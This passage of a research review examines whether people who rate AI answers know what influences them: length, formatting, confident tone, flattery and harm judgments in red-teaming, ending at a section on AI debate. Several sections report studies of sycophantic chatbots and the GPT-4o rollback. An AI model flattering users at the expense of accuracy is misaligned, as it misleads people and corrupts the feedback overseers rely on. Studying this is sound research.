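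As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, L reflects more than length bias. A model told to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may fill the space with useful analysis, which the lawyers would be right to reward. In the original comparisons, the lawyers were also no more likely to prefer the longer piece when the length difference was larger. They may have responded more to which piece was longer than to how much longer it was.

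Lawyers from the same pool also scored the work against criteria that legal experts had written for each task. The higher-quality piece scored higher only 54.2% of the time, so the criteria barely separated work that lawyers did separate when they simply chose between pieces. When choosing, the lawyers may have been rewarding length, which the criteria ignored, or they may have recognised strengths that the experts had not managed to write down.

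### Longer explanations and greater confidence

An experiment on trust gives better evidence that unhelpful extra words can sway people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people an AI model's answers to 40 questions each and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short explanation or none. For one of the three AI models, the long and short versions had median lengths of 115 and 34 words, and answers without an explanation were typically nine words long. The researchers also varied how sure the model sounded, balancing this across the three lengths.

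People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.50. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

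A short explanation differs from no explanation in more than length, because it also gives a reason to believe the answer. Comparing long explanations with short ones isolates length better, though the long ones also contained more reasoning. Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects, so they could not easily check that reasoning. Raters who assess answers outside their own field have the same difficulty.

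*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the presence of an explanation. Explanations tended to raise people's confidence and their opinion of the AI model's response, whether or not its answer was correct. In a final questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had submitted a different answer from the model's when it gave no explanation. What they had noticed about their own behaviour matched the result for the whole group. However, their comments don't show whether they knew that a longer explanation would be more convincing.

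Steyvers and colleagues ended their experiments by asking participants how much they knew about the topics, but did not ask what had made them confident. No published study appears to have changed the length or layout of AI answers and then asked raters whether the change had affected their judgments.

Bharadwaj and colleagues required every crowdworker to justify each choice in writing, so they have about 300 explanations of choices between longer and shorter versions of the same answer, but their paper reports no analysis of them. A simple first step would be to count how many explanations mentioned length, separately for people who chose the longer version and people who chose the shorter one. For now, the closest evidence comes from reasons that raters wrote during ordinary annotation.

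### Reasons that match a visible difference

Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and Movva and colleagues used these explanations to check their features. For 5,000 pairs, they gave a language model the rater's explanation and the four or so features on which the two answers differed most. The model matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one of these features. It matched 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features that were not active in the pair.

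Movva and colleagues found this agreement surprising because they had expected raters to struggle to describe their own reasoning. They wanted to show that the features meant something to people, and the result supports that. But the agreement is a weak test of self-knowledge, because a match shows only that the rater mentioned a real difference between the answers. If only one answer has bullet points, a rater who writes "clearly laid out" will match the formatting feature even if she chose that answer because it agreed with her politics.

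When Wu's raters praised a feature that only the rejected answer had, their explanations would also have counted as matches here, because the feature distinguished the two answers. An observer who saw only the answers and was told which had won would probably also give matching explanations often, by naming a difference between them.

The rate also overstates how often raters mentioned a particular difference, because each explanation had about four chances to match. If those chances were independent and equally likely, a single active feature would match about 21% of explanations, and a random feature about 10%. Raters would then have left any given difference unmentioned about four times in five. This doesn't show that they were unaware of it, because many explanations were brief.

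A stronger test would measure whether a rater's explanations predict her other votes. Movva and colleagues had already estimated how strongly individual raters favoured lists over paragraphs. They could check whether the raters who complained about bullet points in one half of their conversations were the ones who tended to vote against them in the other half. A positive result would show only that raters know their general taste, as the PRISM participants' requests about length do.

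### Keywords in written justifications

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a rougher but much larger record of what raters mention. For this dataset of over 40,000 samples, more than 6,400 people compared pairs of AI answers and justified each choice in one or two sentences. The researchers then counted how many justifications contained words they associated with each of five attributes. The table compares the results with those for HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset whose guidelines did not limit justifications to two sentences.

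| Attribute | Some of the keywords | HelpSteer3, all tasks | HelpSteer3, coding tasks | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | clear, relevant, redundant, format, bulleted | 49.5% | 54.0% | 66.5% |
| Correctness | accurate, complete, wrong, missing | 49.4% | 55.1% | 67.7% |
| Verbosity | concise, shorter, detailed, thorough | 31.2% | 38.0% | 46.5% |
| Helpfulness | helpful, useful, instruction | 16.5% | 19.6% | 39.2% |
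| Complexity | simple, easier, depth | 9.2% | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Average length of justification | | 215 characters | 247 characters | 483 characters |

Nearly a third of the justifications contained a word about length or detail. The table gives no separate figure for layout, because Wang and colleagues counted words such as "bulleted" and "format" together with "clear" and "relevant". By their count, the share that mentioned layout must be below 49.5%, and could be far lower.

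The figure for length is also imprecise. The keyword list includes "detailed" and "thorough", which raters may use to praise the content rather than the length. The researchers also drew their keywords from the most common words in the justifications, so they will have missed rarer ways of mentioning length.

How often raters mention a cue depends heavily on how much they write. In HelpSteer2, justifications were more than twice as long, and raters mentioned every attribute more often. A rater who writes only two sentences may leave out a response's length simply because she had something more important to say.

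The guidelines probably influenced the reasons raters gave, too. They told raters that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the ranking. Raters were to penalise padding as a lack of clarity and treat an answer that was too short as incomplete. If two answers seemed tied, they were to prefer the shorter one slightly. A rater who followed these instructions might reject an answer for being too long and write that it was "repetitive", which the researchers would count under coherence.

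The coding tasks hint at this influence. Their guidelines asked raters to check whether the code had enough comments, and Wang and colleagues think this is why raters mentioned verbosity more often in those tasks. The instruction may have changed how raters judged, or only the words they used to explain their judgments. Keyword counts can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Wang and colleagues did not compare the raters' written reasons with how strongly length or layout predicted their choices.

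### In defence of longer answers

Raters who prefer longer answers are not necessarily mistaken, since a longer answer may explain a step that a shorter one skips. Many people would presumably endorse this preference if someone pointed it out to them, since many more PRISM participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones. Lists and headings can also make an answer easier to use, and under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters should generally prefer more readable formatting.

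The experiments fit this defence fairly well. People did not favour answers that a language model had merely lengthened, but lawyers did favour longer legal work, which may have contained more analysis. If raters respond to information rather than word count, a rater who says "it was more detailed" is explaining her choice correctly.

People also disagree about how much detail they want. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined pairs on which raters had chosen different answers. Zhang and colleagues judged that the disagreement came partly from verbosity in 38% of the cases they coded from one dataset and 44% from another, and partly from format in 20% and 32%. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues treat such disagreements as differences in taste, not errors, though they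 assigned the causes themselves without asking the raters.

Opposite tastes like these can cancel out in an average. If half the raters preferred the long answer about necklaces and half the short one, a regression on all their votes would show no effect of length, and raters who correctly said length had mattered would appear to be wrong.

In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants trusted longer explanations more but were no better at recognising wrong answers. A rater who says she chose an answer for its detail may be right about her reason, but if she also took the detail as a sign of accuracy, her vote could still reward a well-explained mistake.

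## Confident answers and flattering answers

A confident tone can mislead a rater in the same way as extra detail, by making an answer seem more accurate than it is. She may then report, quite sincerely, that she judged it on accuracy. Suppose that for an invented rater, on a standardised scale,

perceived accuracy = 0.5 × actual accuracy + 0.4 × confident tone

score = 0.8 × perceived accuracy

Combining the two equations gives

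score = 0.4 × actual accuracy + 0.32 × confident tone

The rater is right that her impression of accuracy decided the score. But tone affected the score almost as much as actual accuracy did, and she would know this only if she knew how she had formed that impression. Whether she appears to have self-insight depends on whose accuracy ratings the researcher uses. A regression that includes her own ratings gives tone a weight of zero, so her account looks perfect. With an expert's ratings instead, the weight on tone is 0.32 and she looks mistaken.

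### Factual errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave an early demonstration that tone affects judgments of accuracy. They had AI models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the style with hidden instructions. These told the model to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to sound authoritative, to use simple language, or to use complex language.

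One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers themselves also checked 300 answers for each type of error.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for answers written to sound assertive. Crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without a style instruction, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

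Assertiveness also correlated 0.68 with overall quality, but this is weaker evidence about tone. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness made answers seem better or good answers seemed more assertive. The instructions also changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and offered to explain regular gin instead. A rater may mark that answer down because it lacks the recipe. The comparison of factual errors is more convincing because the researchers checked the content separately and left out refusals, which the cautious instruction had made much more common.

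All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones. The study shows that tone influenced raters, but not whether they knew it, because Hosking and colleagues didn't ask them what had affected their judgments. The researchers doubted that asking people to justify their scores would fully reveal such biases, but they didn't test this.

### When a bad impression spreads

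In the same study, Hosking and colleagues checked whether crowdworkers were paying attention by sometimes showing them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. For example, a guide to pruning roses might appear under a request for a news summary. In over 97% of cases, crowdworkers correctly rated the mismatched answer below the one next to it.

But the crowdworkers marking errors also judged mismatched answers more likely to be factually wrong and to contradict themselves. Neither problem should depend on the prompt, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers quickly formed a bad overall impression, which then influenced how they judged specific errors. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment showed it when they disliked the cold teacher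 and then found his accent irritating.

Some crowdworkers may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question". That explanation works less well for self-contradiction, because a guide to roses is just as consistent when it is paired with the wrong request.

Nobody had asked these crowdworkers for an overall score, so asking separate people to judge separate attributes may not be enough to keep a general impression out of the ratings. A rater's low score for factuality also cannot confirm her claim that she rejected an answer for being inaccurate, because she may have rejected it first and judged it inaccurate afterwards. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, multiple examples and trained annotators could reduce the problem.

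### Agreement that seems objective

Whether an answer is flattering depends partly on the rater, because the same reply can agree with one person and contradict another. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. This showed that agreement influences people. Later studies also asked people what they thought of the agreeable system, which comes closer to testing whether they noticed the flattery.

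*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. A hidden instruction told the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified or unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving version, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and rated its responses about 9% higher in quality.

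Some participants described the agreeable AI as "objective" or "fair" in their written comments. In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that about 7% of comments on the agreeable AI mentioned objectivity, compared with 8% of comments on the disapproving one. These figures miss anyone who thought the AI was objective but didn't write it down. The comparison is also weak evidence about flattery in particular, because the disapproving AI had instructions to find fault and was no more impartial.

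In another of the experiments, 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict, read advice about it and rated how objective the adviser was. Flattery had a larger effect on those who rated the adviser as more objective. Perceived objectivity may have made the advice more persuasive, but people who were already persuaded may also have been more inclined to call the adviser objective. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't make it less influential.

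Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured perceived bias in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that was told to validate their views, another with one that was told to question them, and a third with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The later experiments covered other political topics and newer models, including GPT-5.

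Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

This comes close to a test of awareness, because the researchers designed the chatbots to agree with people and then measured whether people thought the chatbots were biased. But a supporter of gun control may notice that the chatbot agrees with her and assume it does so because she is right. Nothing in her conversation would show her that it would have agreed just as readily with an opponent. If she calls the chatbot unbiased, we also can't tell whether she knows that its agreement made her enjoy the conversation more.

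The third experiment separated validation from factual arguments. Validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly changed people's attitudes. A user could therefore recognise and discount the validation but still be swayed by the facts the chatbot had chosen, because she can't see what it left out.

### Comparing two chatbots

People may fail to notice flattery even when they can compare two systems. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students each tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic and the other with an ordinary chatbot. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. But they did not rate the two significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment, although a study this small could easily miss a modest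 difference.

Interviewers then asked whether the students had noticed any differences between the chatbots. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot simply reinforcing their ideas. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and the remaining 12 had noticed none.

Some students blamed themselves for differences the researchers had created. One believed the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions. That is plausible, but students' questions contained misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots, so poorer questions probably don't explain the overall difference in results.

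Twelve students said that chatbots they used in real life were too agreeable. Eight of them had not described the two chatbots in the study as differing in agreeableness. Knowing that chatbots tend to flatter people therefore did not ensure that students recognised when a chatbot was flattering them.

Outsiders can recognise flattery, at least when researchers ask about it. In two studies for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), a total of 586 people read someone else's conversation with a chatbot. They rated chatbots instructed to flatter the user as more sycophantic than those instructed to challenge the user. The flattery may have been easier to recognise because it wasn't directed at them, or because the questionnaire included statements such as "Showed excessive flattery." Giving the same questionnaire to the person in the conversation and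 to an outside reader would help separate these explanations.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had to weigh users' approval against its own testers' concerns when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's explanation of what went wrong.

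Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the model, and concluded that they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

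OpenAI's testers may have been reacting to sycophancy without being able to name it. They were experienced model designers looking for changes, while ordinary users had little reason to look. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, and it believes this probably contributed to the sycophancy. A thumbs-up doesn't include a reason, so we can't tell from OpenAI's account whether users missed the flattery or noticed and enjoyed it.

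### Knowing about flattery and liking it

People may know that an AI is flattering them and still prefer it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. They were more likely than others to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

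These answers suggest that many people knew they were choosing the sycophantic AI for its company rather than its judgment. But people can feel understood without realising that this is because the AI agreed with them.

People may also have understandable reasons for rating a less sycophantic AI lower. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the version that prioritised accuracy as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. In a separate test with factual questions, this version answered correctly 81.9% of the time when a user repeatedly challenged it, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model. But participants were discussing matters such as a four-day working week, where they might never have noticed this advantage, and they may have known exactly why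 they disliked the more accurate version.

Other users seem to have noticed the flattery only later. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes accounts from ChatGPT users who lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work was based on flattery. Others welcomed the validation and said it had helped them. These accounts don't show how common either reaction is.

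If people already know about the flattery and accept it, a warning should barely change their ratings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this could harm their relationships and well-being. The table shows how each group differed from people who saw no banner, in standard deviations.

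| Measure | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The warnings made people slightly more sceptical of the AI, so at least some had probably not fully allowed for its flattery. Participants may also have guessed that they were expected to give lower ratings after a warning. The warnings did not significantly change how understood and cared for people felt, which fits with people enjoying the validation even when they knew about the flattery.

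Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reliably reducing its influence. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because warnings had similar estimated effects on how objective people thought the AI was and on their belief that they were in the right. The results also can't rule out an effect on that belief as large as the one on trust. Still, the study gives no reason to assume that people who know about flattery can resist it.

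A better test would measure how much each rater rewards agreement. Researchers could ask a rater for her views on many contested topics, then randomly vary whether the AI agreed with her on each. The captured weight of agreement would be the difference between her average scores for answers that agreed with her and answers that didn't. She would then estimate that difference. The researchers could compare her accuracy with that of an observer who had seen her views, the answers and her scores, as Morris and colleagues did for homes and films.

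The researchers could test whether the rater endorsed the influence of agreement on her scores by showing her the same AI's answers to someone with opposite views and letting her revise those scores. A rater who knew about the flattery and liked it would have little reason to change them. If she had accurately estimated the flattery's effect but still lowered her scores, she would have known that agreement swayed her but not wanted it to.

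## Harm ratings in red-teaming

A person who rates harm has to judge what might happen if someone acted on the answer, and the text doesn't show this directly. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful output, and either the tester or a separate reviewer rates the harm, though many researchers now use an automated classifier instead.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early, large red-teaming effort at Anthropic, in which 324 crowdworkers had nearly 39,000 conversations with AI models. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, they rated the success of the red-teaming attempt from 0 to 4. The researchers chose not to define "harmful". Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale.

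The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.32 for the tester and reviewers together, 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and 0.55 when they also excluded the tester. Testers may therefore have judged their own work a little differently from the reviewers. These figures don't show whether testers were more generous, or whether anyone was wrong about their own reasons, since raters who know exactly what they mean by harm can still define it differently.

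Some raters may also have been unable to check the answers, so they could judge only how dangerous the answers looked. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowdworkers knew enough to judge answers about weapons or drugs, and some of the home addresses the models gave out seemed to be invented.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Wan also personally labelled 1,040 outputs using written criteria. An answer that complied with a request about weapons or hacking counted as harmful even if its steps wouldn't work. Fake news had to be believable enough to do damage to count. The researchers found that judgments still depended on what the annotator could verify. For example, someone who programs can tell whether code would run, but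 may believe an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

### Four kinds of response

Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- no real opinion, where the rater gives a score only because the task requires one
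- an opinion built on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment
- a product of the question or task, such as a misread instruction
- a settled preference, which should stay much the same over time and across wordings

The idea that people can give responses without having opinions comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

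Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant scored identical answers from the same model to the same message at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to the task and one to a real but unsettled preference. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another was rating a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and gave it 87 and then 54. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

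Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They couldn't think of one for greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, so they classed all 18 inconsistencies over these as having no real opinion behind them. But PRISM participants scored up to four opening answers side by side, and the researchers did not require the competing answers to be the same. A participant might reasonably give a plain greeting 100 beside three strange replies and 50 beside a warmer one.

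Chen and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, which is probably far too high. Their robustness check counted 43,933 similar pairs, 55% of which had scores at least 15 points apart. If the 29,347 answers they analysed came in sets of four, there would be about 44,000 pairs within those sets. The check therefore seems to have paired different answers to the same message, which participants were supposed to score differently. The main count found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, a rate of 20%.

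### The same request in different words

The evidence on harm comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI had answered each one helpfully and accurately. They rated requests rather than outputs, so refusals, which strongly affected arena votes, could not affect these ratings.

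Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar requests, three of which they considered equivalent in meaning.

| Subject of the request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
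| Operating a nuclear reactor unsafely | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, many raters' scores changed a lot but the averages barely moved, so neither wording consistently seemed worse. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points. One rater gave the first wording 100 and the second 0.

This suggests that wording can influence harm ratings, although a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The second reactor request mentioned maximising power output, which might sound like ordinary engineering to someone who knows little about reactors. Nobody asked the raters for reasons, so the study doesn't show whether the rater who gave 100 and 0 knew that the phrasing had changed her impression.

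### The less consistent half of the raters

To measure inconsistency across all 150 requests, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped them by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that her ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random.

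The paper's main reported result is that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points, but its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference in mean rating between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

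Li and colleagues estimated the flips by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two counts, as a share of the 150 requests. The researchers had also aimed for nearly two-thirds of the requests to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can easily change a majority.

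A more serious problem is that the ratio can penalise careful raters. Suppose two invented raters score five requests on one theme, ordered from mild to severe:

| | Scores | Variance | Ratio, if random sets have a variance of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 88, 90, 91, 92, 94 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Rater B | 20, 35, 50, 70, 85 | 546 | 0.91 |

Rater B looks almost random by this measure, even though she distinguished the requests more sharply than Rater A and put them in the right order. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests at many levels of harm, so some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been like her. This could also help explain why raters with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65), since someone who scores everything on an alarming theme near 90 will look both strict and consistent.

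Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain inconsistent ratings, because inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. Li and colleagues had already excluded eight people who failed such checks. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, though someone can pass three checks and still lose concentration over 150 requests.

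Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that better statistical models of noise could handle the problem. They argue that a missing opinion needs different treatment from an unstable one, and that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, so their errors don't cancel out. The second point is only as strong as the ratio it relies on. They accept that nobody yet knows how common these effects are in other datasets, and suggest showing each rater 5–8% of the items twice to find out with little extra rating.

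### Consistent raters who are wrong about their reasons

Even a perfect measure of inconsistency wouldn't show whether raters know what influences them. A rater might give a score of 90 to every answer that mentions explosives, including a history lesson about mining, yet say she judges only whether an answer could help someone cause harm. Her scores would be consistent, but she would be wrong about her reasons. Another rater might score one answer 40 on Monday and 70 on Thursday, and explain that the technical language reassured her the first time. That explanation may be correct even though her scores are inconsistent.

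The same could be true of the participant who scored the Kanye West answer 87 one time and 54 another. If it seemed balanced to him one time and evasive the other, he could have given a true reason each time. Researchers could check whether PRISM participants' written comments changed with their scores.

Inconsistent ratings make self-knowledge harder to measure. Suppose a rater knows her average weights exactly, but the weights estimated from one batch of her ratings correlate only 0.5 with those from another. We would then expect her stated weights to correlate with the estimated ones at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71.

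Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks also miss raters who consistently apply an unusual definition. If a rater counts anything offensive as harmful, researchers would discover this only by asking her or by comparing her pattern of ratings with other people's.

### Reasons for harm ratings

There is very little direct evidence about whether harm raters know which cues influence their ratings. No published study appears to have compared the weight raters say they give each cue with the weight estimated from their ratings.

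DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, can't show whether raters' explanations match their verdicts, because the researchers calculated the verdicts from the explanations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had people answer 16 questions about each of 350 chatbot conversations, such as whether it contained misinformation or unfair bias. After removing low-quality work, they had ratings from 104 people. If someone answered "yes" to any question, the researchers recorded that person's verdict as unsafe and treated the "yes" as the explanation. A rater who ticked "unfair bias" because she disliked the chatbot's tone would therefore still appear to know her reasons.

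The crowd's majority verdict differed from an expert's on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd did not. The crowd raters may have missed something or set a different threshold for harm, but neither would mean they misunderstood their own judgments.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, estimate the rules each rater applies from the rater's labels, partly because they consider people's own explanations unreliable. Their method checks a text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and gives each concept a weight of zero or more according to how strongly it predicts that the rater will call the text unsafe. When they applied the method to the DICES dataset, they found that demographic groups differed in which safety concerns counted most. They did not ask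 raters to state their own weights, so they did not test whether self-reports are unreliable.

Raters' backgrounds also predicted their ratings in PluriHarms, but only weakly. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher harm ratings, while men and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Raters' traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the requests. Li and colleagues point out that they chose requests that differed widely in harm, which limited how much traits could explain.

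A rater who explains a harm rating without mentioning her background may still have reported her reasons accurately, since her background may have shaped those reasons without being one of them.

PluriHarms could support a better test. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests, and its predictions for the other 50 were off by about 20 points on average. The error was 23 points when GPT-4.1 had only a written profile of the person's values, which it had inferred from the same ratings, and 26 when it had no information about the person. If profiles written by the raters themselves gave better predictions, that would suggest the raters knew something about their judgments that was missing from GPT-4.1's profiles.

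*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest record of raters' reasons. In this study, 637 people rated how harmful AI-generated images were and could add comments. Many said that distorted faces or poor image quality made an image more disturbing, although the task's categories covered only bias, sexual content and violence. Raters who saw an image generated from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" wrote that people could mistake the paint for blood.

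These raters named influences nobody had asked about, which counts against the idea that people can only repeat the official criteria. But they left comments on only 16.8% of their ratings, and a third of them never commented. The comments also don't show whether distortion raised the harm scores of the people who mentioned it or influenced those who said nothing.

### Fatigue and distress

Rating harm can be tiring and upsetting, and fatigue or distress could change people's judgments without appearing in the reasons they give. The evidence on fatigue comes from a different task, sentiment labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the later batches. The rise was clear for two of the three.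 This may mean they were paying less attention, but the run lengths don't show whether they realised it.

Reported distress among raters differs widely between two surveys. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62% of annotators said at some point that labelling toxic text affected their well-being more negatively than similar work without it. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), only 12 of 533 completed surveys reported a worse effect than similar tasks. Raters in the later study could skip conversations they didn't want to judge, and the researchers suspect that this helped. Neither survey measured whether distress changed the ratings.

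A recent proposal suggests that it might, and that the change could end up in trained models. In simplified form,

rating = judgment of the output + shift shared by distressed raters + individual error

Averaging over many raters reduces individual error but not the shift they share. The proposal describes a plan to audit public models for traces of such a shift but reports no results. Finding traces would not show whether the raters had noticed their judgments changing.

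## Judges of AI debates

Someone who rates an answer about an unfamiliar weapon or drug often can't tell whether it is true. Debate gives that person a second AI system with a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. Developers would train the two debaters to persuade a less informed judge, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

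Debate training rewards whatever arguments win, so judges have to respond to the truth of the arguments more than to their delivery. It also helps if judges can say why a case won. If a judge writes that one quotation decided her verdict, the other side can show that it was taken out of context, if it was. But if a confident tone persuaded her without her knowing, she can't report it, and the debaters can't respond to it.

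Most of the human experiments use QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, mostly old science-fiction stories. The debaters have read the story, but the judge has seen little or none of it. The judge chooses between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and would be right half the time by guessing.

### Arguments that did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first of these experiments, which found no benefit from debate. Fourteen experienced writers each argued for an assigned answer, chose up to three excerpts to support it, and earned a bonus whenever a judge picked it. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. They saw the story alone, with the excerpts, or with both the excerpts and the arguments.

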